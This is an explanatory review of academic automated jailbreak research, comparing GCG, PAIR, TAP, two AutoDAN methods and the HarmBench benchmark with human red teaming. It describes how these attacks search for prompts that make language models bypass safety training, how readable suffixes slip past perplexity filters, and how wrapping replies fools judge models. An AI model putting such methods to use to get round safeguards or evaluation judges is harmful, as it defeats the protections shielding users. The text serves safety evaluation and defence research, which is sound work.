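# What academic automated jailbreak research claims about replacing human red teamers

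## What the papers say about human red teamers

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model produce content its developer trained it to refuse. Automated jailbreaking uses an algorithm or another language model to find such inputs. People wrote the first jailbreaks by hand and often shared them online as reusable templates. Between July 2023 and February 2024, several groups of researchers, most of them at universities, published five methods for automating the search (GCG, PAIR, TAP and two separate methods named AutoDAN) and a benchmark, HarmBench, for comparing such methods. All six papers start from the shortcomings of manual work. Human testers do more than write jailbreaks, so how much the papers imply about them depends on what else their work involves.

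### Testing by hand

Red teaming means testing a system by playing the attacker, to find failures before real attackers do. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces the practice to US military simulations of the 1960s that aimed to anticipate Soviet threats. For AI, *STAR* (2024) adopts the definition of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body: "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or threats to infrastructure. By this definition, a red team should give its client an overall picture of the system's risks as well as specific ways to make it fail. A working jailbreak is one of those specific ways and adds only a little to the overall picture.

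Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, described how the AI company Anthropic did this by hand. They recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, nearly all through Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace, and collected 38,961 attacks. Each worker held an open-ended conversation with a model, usually of one to four turns, and tried to make it behave badly. After every turn the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, and at the end rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The researchers supplied a short list of example topics but let the workers choose what to attack. They also let the workers decide what counted as "harmful", because they considered the concept complex and subjective. Workers on Mechanical Turk were paid between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations. Roughly 50 workers produced about 80% of the attacks.

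*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced TAP, reports that OpenAI had experts from a variety of fields write prompts by hand to expose GPT-4's failures, and trained the model against what they found.

The idea of automating some of this work predates the jailbreak papers. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), most of them at DeepMind, wrote in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* that human annotation "is expensive, limiting the number and diversity of test cases". They used one language model to write questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and a classifier to flag offensive replies. In the simplest version, half a million questions drew 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%.

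Perez and colleagues wanted their approach to "complement manual testing" and called it "one promising tool (among many needed)". They had some evidence for this modest position. Of the questions that paid human adversaries had written for an earlier dataset, 36% were themselves offensive, against 2.3% to 19% of the machine-written questions they compared them with. They took the gap as a sign that people and models probe different weaknesses. A few months later, Ganguli and colleagues summarised the work in stronger terms than Perez and colleagues had used, describing it as using language models "instead of humans as the red team".

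### Cost, coverage and strength

The jailbreak papers claim that automation makes each attack cheaper, covers a wider range of attacks, and, most boldly, finds stronger attacks than people do. These three claims are easy to confuse, partly because the word "scalable" can refer to any of them.

The most common complaint is that writing jailbreaks by hand takes too much work. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG, which searches for a string of text to append to a harmful request. It describes earlier jailbreaks as requiring "significant human ingenuity" and being "brittle in practice". Brittleness adds to the work because somebody has to replace a jailbreak that stops working. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, in which an attacker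 model rewrites a prompt until the target model complies. It calls prompt-level jailbreaks, which are readable prompts that work by something like social engineering, "labor-intensive and non-scalable". *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) says that prompts individual users write by hand face "scalability and adaptability challenges", because they may not keep pace as developers update their models.

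Chao and colleagues report that their method takes an average of 34 seconds and less than $0.03 for each successful jailbreak of Vicuna, an open model. They give no human figure for comparison. Anthropic's rates for human red teamers work out to between $1.50 and $1.90 per conversation, successful or not, so the method seems to save money against an easy target, though the two tasks differ. It is less clear that automation in general does. Chao and colleagues also measured GCG, which ran for 1.8 hours on specialised hardware. When GCG failed on some requests to GPT-3.5, Zou and colleagues had one of their team reword those requests by hand, spending at most 30 seconds on each. Nearly all of them then worked, though the prompts still included the machine-made string, so the human and the machine both contributed.

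Chao and colleagues also raise a welfare concern, that putting people in the loop "exposes human annotators to large corpora of toxic, harmful, and biased text". One work they cite for this is the Anthropic study by Ganguli and colleagues, who had the same concern, warned their workers in advance and encouraged them to stay within their own tolerance. They found that the workers enjoyed the task and had no significant negative emotions. One study with careful precautions does not settle the concern, particularly for people who do such work for years. But automating the prompts only partly addresses it, because somebody may still have to read the replies.

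*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) makes the clearest claim about coverage. It says that companies "currently rely on manual red teaming", which "simply cannot explore the full range" of situations a model might meet. *AutoDAN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) says that readable manual jailbreaks are limited in number "due to the necessity of human creativity", so a provider can collect the known ones and block them, whereas automatic generation is "nearly unlimited".

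However, an automated method can produce many successful attacks without covering many kinds of attack. The most aggressive version of the method that Perez and colleagues tried drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the same word because the model kept repeating one approach that worked.

"The full range" is also ambiguous. It could mean the range of wordings for a given harmful request or the range of harms. The jailbreak methods search over wordings. HarmBench gives each method a fixed list of harmful behaviours, so a method can only find new ways of asking for things that somebody has already listed. Anthropic's crowdworkers chose their own topics, so they could bring up harms that nobody had listed. The earlier work by Perez and colleagues falls between the two. It found leaked training data and real hospital telephone numbers that the chatbot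 gave out as its own, but for targeted tests a person still had to write a short instruction naming the kind of question to generate. So the coverage claim is plausible for wordings, but the papers offer little argument that it holds for harms.

Zou and colleagues come closest to a general claim that automated attacks are stronger than manual ones. They "suspect" that automated attacks, being "faster and more effective than manual engineering", may leave many existing safeguards insufficient. Their caution is warranted, since their experiments compared GCG with other algorithms and one simple manual trick, but not with the best hand-written jailbreaks then in circulation. Liu and colleagues claim an improvement over the particular hand-written prompt that their own method starts from. Zhu and colleagues concede that manual jailbreaks "remain highly transferable and effective to date", which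 is hard to reconcile with the complaint that they are brittle. Chao and colleagues also grant that hand-written prompts are effective, but object to the labour they require.

The TAP paper, by Mehrotra and colleagues, says that automated attacks "reveal more significant flaws" than attacks that need human supervision, because automated attacks scale and people with no understanding of language models can use them. In other words, a flaw is more serious when more people can exploit it. That is reasonable as a statement about risk, but it does not imply that the algorithm finds anything a skilled tester would miss.

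### The part of the job that stays with people

None of the six papers argues outright that human red teamers can be replaced. Chao and colleagues come closest in wording, aiming to automate jailbreaks fully "without a human in the loop", where the loop consists of writing a prompt, reading the reply and writing a better prompt. Mehrotra and colleagues likewise define an automated attack as one that needs no human supervision. They suggest using it to generate the harmful prompts that developers need for safety training, a task that took experts a good deal of time for GPT-4. This would automate prompt writing that people had been doing, but they don't say who would decide what the prompts should be about.

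Even prompt writing still relied on people. Liu and colleagues start their search from a well-known hand-written jailbreak. When they tested the basic form of their algorithm on Meta's Llama 2, adding that starting point raised the success rate from 27% to 42%. Chao and colleagues designed three sets of instructions for their attacker model by hand, and expect that well-defended models "may require greater manual involvement".

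People also chose the harms, which determined what a model's score would measure before any algorithm ran. For AdvBench, the test set that accompanied GCG, Zou and colleagues wrote 100 harmful statements and 50 harmful instructions themselves, then had a model without safety training produce similar ones. Mazeika and colleagues used GPT-4 to condense the usage policies of four AI companies, but several of the authors then wrote the behaviours by hand. They went through the list repeatedly to remove or alter requests that an ordinary person might make for good reasons, such as a student's question about a laboratory technique.

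People also decided what counted as a successful jailbreak. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that telling a real attempt from an evasion may take human judgment. Mazeika and colleagues wrote explicit criteria, under which a clear attempt at the harmful task counts even if the resulting code would not run, and checked their automatic judge against human-labelled replies. Chao and colleagues had three expert annotators label 100 exchanges before choosing a judge. Mehrotra and colleagues graded results by hand alongside GPT-4. This work takes fairly little time because a judge can run unattended once someone has chosen it, but an error at this stage affects every later result.

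A developer with a thousand successful attacks wants to know how many distinct weaknesses they represent, whether any are new, and which could lead to serious harm. The attack papers mostly do not address these questions. Mehrotra and colleagues leave to future work whether TAP can produce jailbreaks that differ significantly from existing ones. Perez and colleagues had already advised that a classifier that raises many false alarms should be used only to nominate candidates for other classifiers or human annotators to check.

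In the experiments in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), no human participant drew a reply that the toxicity classifier scored above 0.5. The paper presents this as evidence that automation finds cases "humans might overlook". The automated method's successes include a polite reply from Llama 2, scored at 0.987, explaining that cats lack the emotional intelligence to be friends with people.

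## How the automated attacks work and how they compare with hand-written jailbreaks

All five attack methods use a search instead of a person to write jailbreaks. They differ in what guides the search and where its first draft comes from. GCG and the two AutoDANs are white-box methods, which use the weights of the model they attack. PAIR and TAP are black-box methods, which need only the target's replies, so they can attack closed models such as GPT-4 directly. The researchers ran their tests on models from 2023 and 2024 that newer ones have since replaced. The scores record how the methods compared with one another and with hand-written prompts at the time, but they are a poor guide to how easily a current model breaks.

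### GCG and its cost

A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. People who wrote jailbreaks by hand had already tried to make models begin their replies by agreeing, in the hope that the rest would follow. Zou and colleagues turned this trick into something an algorithm can optimise. They fix an opening in which the model agrees and restates the request, then search for a suffix that makes this opening as probable as possible. If $x$ is the whole prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_H$ are the tokens of the opening, the quantity to minimise, called the loss, is

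$$L(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

The loss is the negative log probability of the reply's opening, so a lower loss means the opening is more likely. It leaves out the rest of the reply, so a low loss does not guarantee that the model goes on to comply.

Minimising the loss is hard because text comes in discrete units. An attack on an image classifier can shift a pixel slightly and check whether that helped, but there is no small step from one word to another. Trying every replacement at every position in a 20-token suffix would take hundreds of thousands of model runs for a single change. GCG uses the gradient, which estimates how changing each token would affect the loss, to shortlist replacements at every position. The estimate is rough, so GCG then runs the model on a random sample of the shortlisted replacements to get their exact losses, and keeps the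 best one. It repeats these steps hundreds of times.

With a separate suffix for each request, GCG succeeded on 99 of 100 harmful behaviours on Vicuna-7B and 56 of 100 on Llama 2. But Vicuna was an easy target. AutoPrompt, an older method that tests changes to only one position in the suffix at each step, succeeded on 95 behaviours on Vicuna and 45 on Llama 2. The gap between the two methods was much wider when the model had to reproduce an exact harmful sentence, where GCG scored 88% on Vicuna and AutoPrompt 25%. The closest automated equivalent of a hand-written template is a single suffix that can be reused across requests. Zou and colleagues optimised one on 25 behaviours and tested it on 100 new ones, where it worked on 98% on Vicuna and 84% on Llama 2.

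GCG's search takes a lot of computation. In the comparison by Chao and colleagues, it ran for 500 steps with 512 candidates at each, or about 256,000 queries per behaviour, while PAIR needed a few dozen at most on the models it could usually break. The attacker runs GCG's queries on a model on their own hardware, so they don't have to send 256,000 messages to a company.

In that comparison, GCG scored only 56% on the larger Vicuna-13B and 2% on Llama 2. Liu and colleagues, however, measured 45% for GCG on Llama 2. The papers used different requests, settings and judges, so comparing methods within a paper is safer than comparing them across papers.

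### Perplexity filters and the two AutoDANs

GCG's suffixes look like gibberish, which gives defenders an easy way to spot them. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. For a text of $n$ tokens it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right).$$

A perplexity of 100 means roughly that the model was as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely tokens. A perplexity filter flags any prompt above a set threshold.

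Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, set their perplexity filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain harmful request in AdvBench. On five open models, at most 1% of GCG's prompts got through. The filter also flagged up to about one in ten ordinary instructions, which they thought too many to reject outright, so they suggested passing flagged prompts on to other defences. They then tested an adapted version of GCG that included perplexity in its loss. As the weight on perplexity grew, the attack soon did worse than sending the harmful request with no jailbreak. They attributed this partly to the weak text optimisers available at the time, and left open whether better ones would appear.

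Hand-written jailbreaks don't have this problem. Liu and colleagues measured a perplexity of about 23 for a well-known one, against 1,532 for GCG's prompts on Vicuna. At this point, people could write attacks that passed for normal text, but the leading algorithm could not. The two AutoDAN methods, both named after the hand-written "Do Anything Now" jailbreak, were attempts to close this gap, but they work quite differently.

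Liu and colleagues' AutoDAN is a genetic algorithm, a search modelled on natural selection. A language model first rewords a hand-written starting prompt into a varied population of prompts. Each prompt's fitness score is GCG's loss with the sign reversed. The algorithm keeps the fittest prompts unchanged and alters the others by swapping sentences between them, introducing words that appear in high-scoring prompts, or having the language model reword them again. It uses the target's probabilities but does not need gradients. It took about 12 minutes per request on a high-end processor, somewhat less than GCG.

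This paper does include a hand-written baseline, but it is a single fixed prompt, whereas AutoDAN produced a new prompt for every request. The hand-written prompt succeeded on 34% of requests on Vicuna, 36% on Guanaco (another open model) and 2% on Llama 2. The full version of AutoDAN succeeded on 98%, 98% and 61%. A reply counted as a success if it contained no listed refusal phrase.

In a fairer comparison from the same paper, Liu and colleagues took the prompt AutoDAN had evolved for one request and reused it on the next 20. It succeeded 81% of the time on Vicuna and 28% on Llama 2, still far ahead of the hand-written prompt. GCG's prompts, reused in the same way, scored 31% on Vicuna, slightly below the hand-written one. So the genetic search improved the jailbreak it started from, and not only by tailoring it to each request. However, the experiment tested only one famous hand-written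 prompt, and a person free to revise that prompt might have improved it too.

Zhu and colleagues' AutoDAN starts without an existing jailbreak. It writes a suffix from left to right, one token at a time, and scores each candidate token by how much it raises the probability that the model's reply opens with agreement and how naturally it continues the text so far. As in GCG, it uses gradients to help shortlist candidates, then ranks them by exact evaluation. The attack objective strongly influences the choice when many words would fit, but readability determines it when grammar leaves only one plausible continuation.

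Zhu and colleagues tested suffixes on new requests, with a perplexity filter set to flag 10% of ordinary user prompts. On Vicuna, the filter cut GCG's success rate from 96% to zero but left AutoDAN's at 88%. AutoDAN's suffixes had an average perplexity of 12, compared with a median of 126 for real user prompts, so any threshold that blocked most of them would also have blocked most legitimate prompts. Llama 2 was harder to attack. AutoDAN's best version succeeded 35% of the time there, and its suffixes were much less readable.

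Zhu and colleagues give no success rate for hand-written jailbreaks in their main results, so their paper doesn't show whether the method beats a person. They report that the generated text often used strategies familiar from manual jailbreaks, such as placing a request in a fictional setting, although nobody had supplied those strategies. This favours automation because it suggests that a search can rediscover what people found, but it is weaker evidence that a search finds attacks people would not.

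### PAIR and TAP

PAIR uses conversation instead of token probabilities. An attacker model receives a harmful objective and writes a prompt. The target model replies, and a judge decides whether the reply is a jailbreak. If not, the attacker gets the prompt, reply and verdict back, notes what to improve, and tries again. The target never sees the earlier attempts. Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these conversations in parallel, each for up to three rounds, for at most 90 queries per objective.

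On 100 harmful behaviours, PAIR succeeded on 88% against Vicuna, 73% against Gemini Pro, 51% against GPT-3.5 and 48% against GPT-4, but only 4% against Llama 2 and 3% and 0% against two Claude models. Successful attacks on GPT-4 took 24 queries on average. Readable prompts like PAIR's are harder to catch with a perplexity filter, which lowered the success rate on GPT-4 only to 40%, but the same filter cut the rate on GPT-3.5 to 17%.

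When Chao and colleagues let PAIR's conversations with Vicuna run longer, they found that most jailbreaks came in the first or second round and that further rounds added less and less. PAIR's strength therefore seems to come more from making many fresh attempts than from learning from failed ones, even though its loop resembles a human tester reading a refusal and thinking of a better approach. Vicuna was an easy target, so refinement may matter more against harder ones.

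TAP, by Mehrotra and colleagues, extends PAIR in two ways. At each step the attacker writes several variations of a prompt instead of one, which turns the conversation into a branching tree. An evaluator model also prunes the tree. Before the variations reach the target, the evaluator discards any that have drifted from the original request, and after the target replies, the evaluator keeps only the highest-scoring attempts for the next round.

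On 50 requests to GPT-4, TAP succeeded on 90% with an average of 28.8 queries, and PAIR on 60% with 39.6. (The paper's introduction gives 37.7 queries for PAIR, but in the results that figure is for GPT-3.5.) PAIR's average is higher here than in its own paper partly because Mehrotra and colleagues included failed requests, while Chao and colleagues counted only successes. On closed models, TAP cost less than $3 per request. On Claude 3 Opus, TAP succeeded more often than PAIR, 60% against 24%, but used about twice as many queries.

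These rates may be unreliable because GPT-4 both guided the search and scored the results. A search guided by a judge tends to find replies that the judge wrongly counts as jailbreaks, along with real ones. When Mehrotra and colleagues graded the GPT-4 replies themselves, without knowing which method had produced them, TAP's rate dropped from 90% to 74% and PAIR's stayed at 60%. This reduced TAP's lead from 30 percentage points to 14.

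Mehrotra and colleagues tested the effect of each addition by removing them one at a time in attacks on GPT-4 Turbo. Without branching, the success rate fell from 84% to 48%, even though they repeated the search 40 times and counted an attack as successful if any repetition worked. Without pruning of off-topic prompts, the success rate fell only to 72%, but the average number of queries rose from 22.5 to 55.4.

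"Tree of Attacks" argues that branching helps because PAIR's parallel conversations all start from the same point, so many of them open with nearly the same strategy. If that is right, PAIR was limited more by a lack of variety than by a lack of effort. A second or third human tester would probably also add variety, since different people start from different ideas.

### PAIR's comparison with public templates

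Chao and colleagues are among the few in this group to compare their attack with a range of hand-written jailbreaks. They took ten templates from a public website, Jailbreak Chat, inserted each harmful request into each template, and reported the average success rate. The templates averaged 20% on GPT-3.5, compared with 51% for PAIR, and 3% on GPT-4, compared with 48% for PAIR. A reader could easily conclude that the algorithm was more than twice as good as people on GPT-3.5 and sixteen times as good on GPT-4.

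The two rates measure different things, so they do not support that reading. PAIR is counted as successful on a request if any of up to 90 attempts works, while the template figure is the chance that one template works on a single try. A person with ten templates would try another if the first failed.

Suppose each of the ten templates works on 20% of requests and their successes are independent. The chance that all ten fail on a given request is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%, so at least one would work on about 89% of requests, well above PAIR's 51%. If instead all ten work on exactly the same requests, trying all of them would still succeed on only 20%. The published averages are compatible with either assumption.

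The same arithmetic applies to the other models in the comparison. The last column below shows the most that ten templates could achieve together if their successes overlapped as little as possible.

| Target | PAIR | Average template | At least one of ten, if independent | Most that ten could reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna | 88% | 56% | over 99% | 100% |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 17% | 84% | 100% |
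| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 20% | 89% | 100% |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 3% | 26% | 30% |

On GPT-4, PAIR beat this set of templates as a whole. The ten templates average 3%, so together they can cover at most about 30% of requests, even if no two work on the same request. For the other three models, the averages are not enough to tell whether it did.

Assuming independence probably overstates the templates' combined success, since requests that resist one jailbreak tend to resist others. Zou and colleagues tried four GCG suffixes on GPT-4, and none worked on more than 35% of requests alone. If the suffixes had worked independently, at least one would have succeeded on 65% or more of requests, but the actual figure was 47%. If the templates overlapped to a similar degree, the true figure for GPT-3.5 would be well below 89%, though it could still be above 51%. Publishing the share of requests that at least one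 template broke would have answered the question.

Chao and colleagues concede that the comparison with hand-written templates is "not necessarily" fair, because they chose the ten most successful templates, which favours the human side. They included the templates only as a reference point for what people can do, and they note that the templates are distinctive enough for a well-designed filter to catch.

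A larger problem is that the comparison leaves out a person's ability to respond to a refusal by rewording the request, combining two templates or dropping both and trying something else. Templates on a public website record what worked for their writers earlier, often on an older model. The comparison therefore tests PAIR only against the published output of human jailbreakers, and tests against people working live came later.

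### What people supply inside the methods

Describing all these results as "human versus machine" is slightly misleading, because the methods build on human work. Liu and colleagues' AutoDAN starts from the same hand-written jailbreak it is compared against, so its score reflects both the human's idea and the algorithm.

PAIR's attacker model writes its own prompts, but it starts from strategies that people gave it rather than from a finished jailbreak. Chao and colleagues wrote three sets of instructions for it, using role-playing, logical appeal and appeals to authority, which they drew from earlier research on persuasion. The instructions include worked examples and explain why an attack might succeed. In one test on Vicuna, removing the examples cut the success rate from 93% to 76%, and the attacker's prompts seemed less creative to the researchers. In another test, they ran each set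 of instructions separately, and one set accounted for 82 of the 88 successes.

Mehrotra and colleagues reused PAIR's attacker instructions for TAP, so both methods rely on the same human advice. TAP also depends heavily on a good evaluator. Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 in that role cut success on GPT-4 Turbo from 84% to 4%, because the weaker model repeatedly misclassified failed attempts as jailbreaks, which ended the search too early. A human tester who can recognise a real jailbreak already has the skill that TAP needs an evaluator model to supply.

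Zhu and colleagues make much the same criticism of PAIR and of genetic methods, and add that a genetic search may produce only variations on the jailbreaks it starts from. GCG and their own AutoDAN arguably come closest to working from scratch, but both try to make the model open its reply by agreeing, a goal that came from manual jailbreaking. Their AutoDAN also gets its readable phrasing from a language model trained on human text.

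The methods are still useful because once somebody has written a seed or a set of instructions, an algorithm can apply it to thousands of requests with little extra labour. But if a developer trains a model to resist role-playing, for example, PAIR's success rate may drop sharply until a person thinks of another strategy to put in its instructions.

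## HarmBench, transfer to other models, and what a success rate measures

Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine different test set-ups in earlier work on automated attacks. They built HarmBench to replace these with a single set-up, and used it to test both hand-written jailbreaks and automated attacks.

### HarmBench's design

HarmBench contains 510 harmful behaviours, 110 of which involve an image. Of the 400 text behaviours, 200 are short requests like those in AdvBench, 100 ask for copyrighted text, and 100 are "contextual", meaning that the request refers to background material supplied with it. The contextual behaviours are meant to test for help that a search engine could not give. One author searched Google for answers to 20 behaviours from each of several test sets, and found them for 50% of the AdvBench sample but none of the contextual sample.

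An attack method first generates test cases for each behaviour. The target model then replies with up to 512 tokens, and a judge marks the reply as a success or a failure. Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences this way.

For everything except copyright, HarmBench's judge is a version of Llama 2 that Mazeika and colleagues trained to reproduce GPT-4's verdicts. It agreed with human labels on 93% of a validation set, compared with 88% for the GPT-4 judge from the PAIR paper and 70% for a rule that looks for refusal phrases. That rule counts any text without a refusal phrase as a jailbreak. When Mazeika and colleagues tested it on random harmless paragraphs, it classified only 28% of them correctly. Liu and colleagues had used a rule of this kind to score AutoDAN.

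HarmBench also forbids attackers from optimising against the judge that produces the final score. PAIR and TAP had originally used the same judge to guide the search and to score the results, so Mazeika and colleagues supplied a second judge for the search. The two judges made 41 and 51 errors on the validation set but shared only 26, so when one wrongly counts an attack as a success, the other will often score it correctly.

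Under the older refusal-phrase rules, changing how many tokens the target model generated moved success rates by up to 30%, and earlier papers had used different lengths. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that this probably reflects judge error, since adding text to the end of a harmful reply rarely makes it harmless. Some of the effect may be real, though, because a model may agree at first and then refuse, and a short excerpt would leave out the refusal.

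### Hand-written templates against the algorithms

HarmBench's "Human Jailbreaks" baseline is a fixed set of templates that people had shared online, with each behaviour inserted as the request. Nobody revised a template after a refusal. The published averages cover different sets of models for different methods, because GCG could not be run on the closed models. The last column below therefore averages only the 19 open models on which Mazeika and colleagues ran every method listed.

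| Attack | Published average | Average on the 19 shared models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GCG | 54% | 54% |
| AutoDAN (Liu and colleagues' version) | 53% | 52% |
| TAP | 45% | 51% |
| PAIR | 41% | 46% |
| Human Jailbreaks | 27% | 34% |
| Plain request, no jailbreak | 25% | 29% |

On the shared models, the algorithms beat the templates by 12 to 20 percentage points. But the templates beat a plain request by only about 5 points, which suggests they were a weak stand-in for human skill.

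On some closed models, the templates did worse than no jailbreak. They succeeded 25% of the time on the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, compared with 21% for plain requests. On the November version, they succeeded 3% of the time, compared with 33% for plain requests. OpenAI may have trained the newer version to resist well-known templates. If so, this is some of the better evidence that hand-written jailbreaks are brittle. PAIR's success rate fell only from 47% to 35% between the same two versions, but PAIR wrote new prompts for each version, while the templates stayed the same.

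The comparison also repeats the averaging problem in PAIR's test against public templates, because the human figure again describes a typical template on one try. But Mazeika and colleagues also replaced the closed models inside PAIR and TAP with the open model Mixtral to save money, which they acknowledge may have weakened the attacks. TAP prompts written earlier with GPT-4 as both target and judge averaged 48% across all the models, even though nobody adapted them to each one. The Mixtral version of TAP did slightly worse, even though it attacked every model directly.

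Success rates varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. AutoDAN succeeded on 75% of behaviours against Zephyr, an open model with little safety training, but on less than 1% against the smallest Llama 2 model, where GCG reached 33%. No attack worked well against every model, and all the models did badly against at least one attack. Model size made no consistent difference within a family.

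GCG's strong average also took a lot of computing time. A single test case took 20 minutes on one A100, a processor designed for AI work, even for a fairly small model. At that rate, one test case for each of the 400 text behaviours would take more than five days per model.

### Training a model against GCG

Automated methods can supply attacks continuously while a model trains, which human testers could hardly do. Mazeika and colleagues demonstrated this with a method called R2D2. They kept a pool of 180 GCG test cases and repeatedly updated a sample of them against the model as it changed. The training made the model less likely to produce the agreeable opening that GCG aims for and more likely to refuse. It also included ordinary conversations to keep the model useful.

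R2D2 worked very well against GCG, which succeeded on 6% of behaviours against it, compared with 70% against Zephyr, the closest comparable model. The success rate of AutoDAN, which shares GCG's objective, fell from 75% to 17%. The benefit was much smaller against attacks that work differently. PAIR's success rate fell from 59% to 48%, and TAP's from 67% to 61%.

Readable prompts from another algorithm break the R2D2 model more than half the time, so a developer who tested it with GCG alone would wrongly conclude that it was close to secure. Mazeika and colleagues suggest training against several diverse attacks, which would probably help, but somebody would still have to notice when the collection lacked an important kind of attack. Testing with hand-written templates would not have revealed the problem, since they succeeded only 14% of the time, about as often as a plain request.

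### Transfer to other models

White-box methods like GCG can threaten closed models only if attacks found on an open model also work on closed ones. Transfer would also save compute, because attacks from one long search could be reused against many models.

Zou and colleagues gave a headline success rate of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but their detailed results show 87% on GPT-3.5 and 47% on GPT-4. Their headline figure of 2.1% for Claude refers to Claude 2, and the rate on the older Claude 1 was 48%. They suggest that GPT models were easier targets because they optimised the suffixes on Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT's replies.

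These rates also depend on pooling, because a request counted as broken if any of four suffixes worked. Three suffixes were short, and the fourth joined them together. On GPT-3.5, the best short suffix succeeded on 47% of requests, the joined one on 80%, and the four pooled on 87%. On PaLM-2, a Google model, no single suffix exceeded 37%, but the pooled rate was 66%. Pooling can raise a success rate but not lower it, so a pooled rate is not comparable with the rate of a method that gets one attempt.

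Chao and colleagues later tested prompts that GCG had optimised on Vicuna and got much lower success rates, particularly for GPT-4. HarmBench includes a third test, which uses suffixes optimised on Vicuna and Llama 2 models.

| | Zou and colleagues | Chao and colleagues | Mazeika and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 87% (March 2023 version) | 57% (November 2023) | 39% (June 2023), 43% (November 2023) |
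| GPT-4 | 47% (March 2023) | 4% (January 2024) | 22% (June 2023), 22% (November 2023) |
| Claude 2 | 2% | 0% (version 2.1) | 3% (both 2 and 2.1) |
| Judge | Refusal phrases | Llama Guard | HarmBench's judge |
| What counts | Any of four suffixes works | One prompt works | Share of test cases that work |

The fall from 47% to 4% on GPT-4 therefore has several possible causes. Chao and colleagues attacked a model released ten months later. Zou and colleagues had shared their findings with OpenAI before publication, so the company had time to respond. Chao and colleagues also allowed one prompt instead of four, and their judge, Llama Guard, missed 47% of the jailbreaks in their own check. But they counted only prompts that had already worked on Vicuna, which would tend to raise their rates. The published figures don't show how much each difference contributed.

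HarmBench's results for plain requests help show how much the suffixes add to the success rate. On the June 2023 version of GPT-4, the transferred suffixes succeeded 22% of the time and plain requests 21%. On Gemini Pro, both succeeded 18% of the time. On the November version of GPT-4, the suffixes raised the rate from 9% to 22%. So there was some transfer, but a good part of the raw success rate was not due to it.

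Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, made this subtraction their main measure. They repeated GCG's optimisation three times for each combination of open models that Zou and colleagues had used, then tried the suffixes on 13 open models. The suffixes often worked on some models, but on average they added nothing on Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and one version of Starling. All three had gone through preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse replies. Even between the two sizes of Llama 2, suffixes did not transfer reliably.

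Meade and colleagues did reproduce the transfer to GPT-3.5, and they claim only that GCG does not reliably find widely transferable suffixes, not that none exist. HarmBench contains a partial counterexample to their result on Llama 2. Suffixes optimised on the two smaller Llama 2 models and two Vicuna models scored 22% on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, compared with 3% for plain requests.

Three runs may also be too few to find the best suffixes. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, generated 1,200 GCG suffixes on a small Gemma model, each optimised for a single request, and tested them on 741 harmful instructions. Most worked on more than 2% of the instructions, while the strongest worked on between 20% and 60%. The stronger suffixes had an unusually large influence on the model's internal state just before it began to reply,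 which outweighed the influence of the harmful request itself. An attacker needs only one strong suffix, so an average over a few runs can understate the danger. But Ben-Tov and colleagues tested how well suffixes generalise to new requests on the same model. Their result makes it more plausible, but does not show, that rare suffixes also transfer well between models.

Readable prompts seem to transfer more evenly across models. In tests by Chao and colleagues, prompts that PAIR developed on Vicuna worked 27% of the time on GPT-4 and 25% on Gemini, while GCG's worked 4% of the time on each. GCG's did slightly better on GPT-3.5, and neither method's prompts worked more than 1% of the time on Llama 2 or Claude. Chao and colleagues think readable prompts exploit weaknesses that models share because they learn from similar data. The same should be true of jailbreaks written by people, so transfer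 is not obviously an advantage of automation.

### What counts as a success

HarmBench counts a clear attempt as a success even if the result is wrong. This makes sense because if only working malware counted, an incompetent model would look safer than a competent one, even though neither had refused. Scoring attempts tests only whether the model's safeguards held.

But the resulting number is a poor measure of harm. A small model that confidently produces useless instructions scores the same as a capable one that produces correct instructions. The finding that size makes no difference to robustness also depends on this rule. For copyright behaviours, where HarmBench requires the actual text, attacks succeeded more often against the largest models. Mazeika and colleagues attribute this to smaller models being unable to recite the material. A human expert could read the successful replies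 and judge which would help a criminal, but that would be a separate measurement.

### How reliable the judges are

Recent checks have found larger problems with judges than you would expect from HarmBench's 93% agreement rate. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared judges with human labels on 596 replies from HarmBench's validation set. HarmBench's own judge caught 97% of the real jailbreaks, but about one in six of the replies it flagged were not jailbreaks according to the human labels. Its success rate on this set would therefore be about 17% higher than the rate based on human labels (for example, 35% instead of 30%).

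Three general-purpose language models that the researchers prompted to act as judges had the opposite problem, catching only between 6% and 65% of the real jailbreaks. Using the worst of them would give a success rate less than a tenth of the true one on the same replies.

These judges were also easy to fool. Wrapping a harmful reply in innocent-sounding text, without altering the reply itself, changed each language-model judge's verdict at least 57% of the time. HarmBench's judge changed its verdict at most 6.7% of the time, though a GCG attack on the judge itself reversed 21 of 30 correct verdicts.

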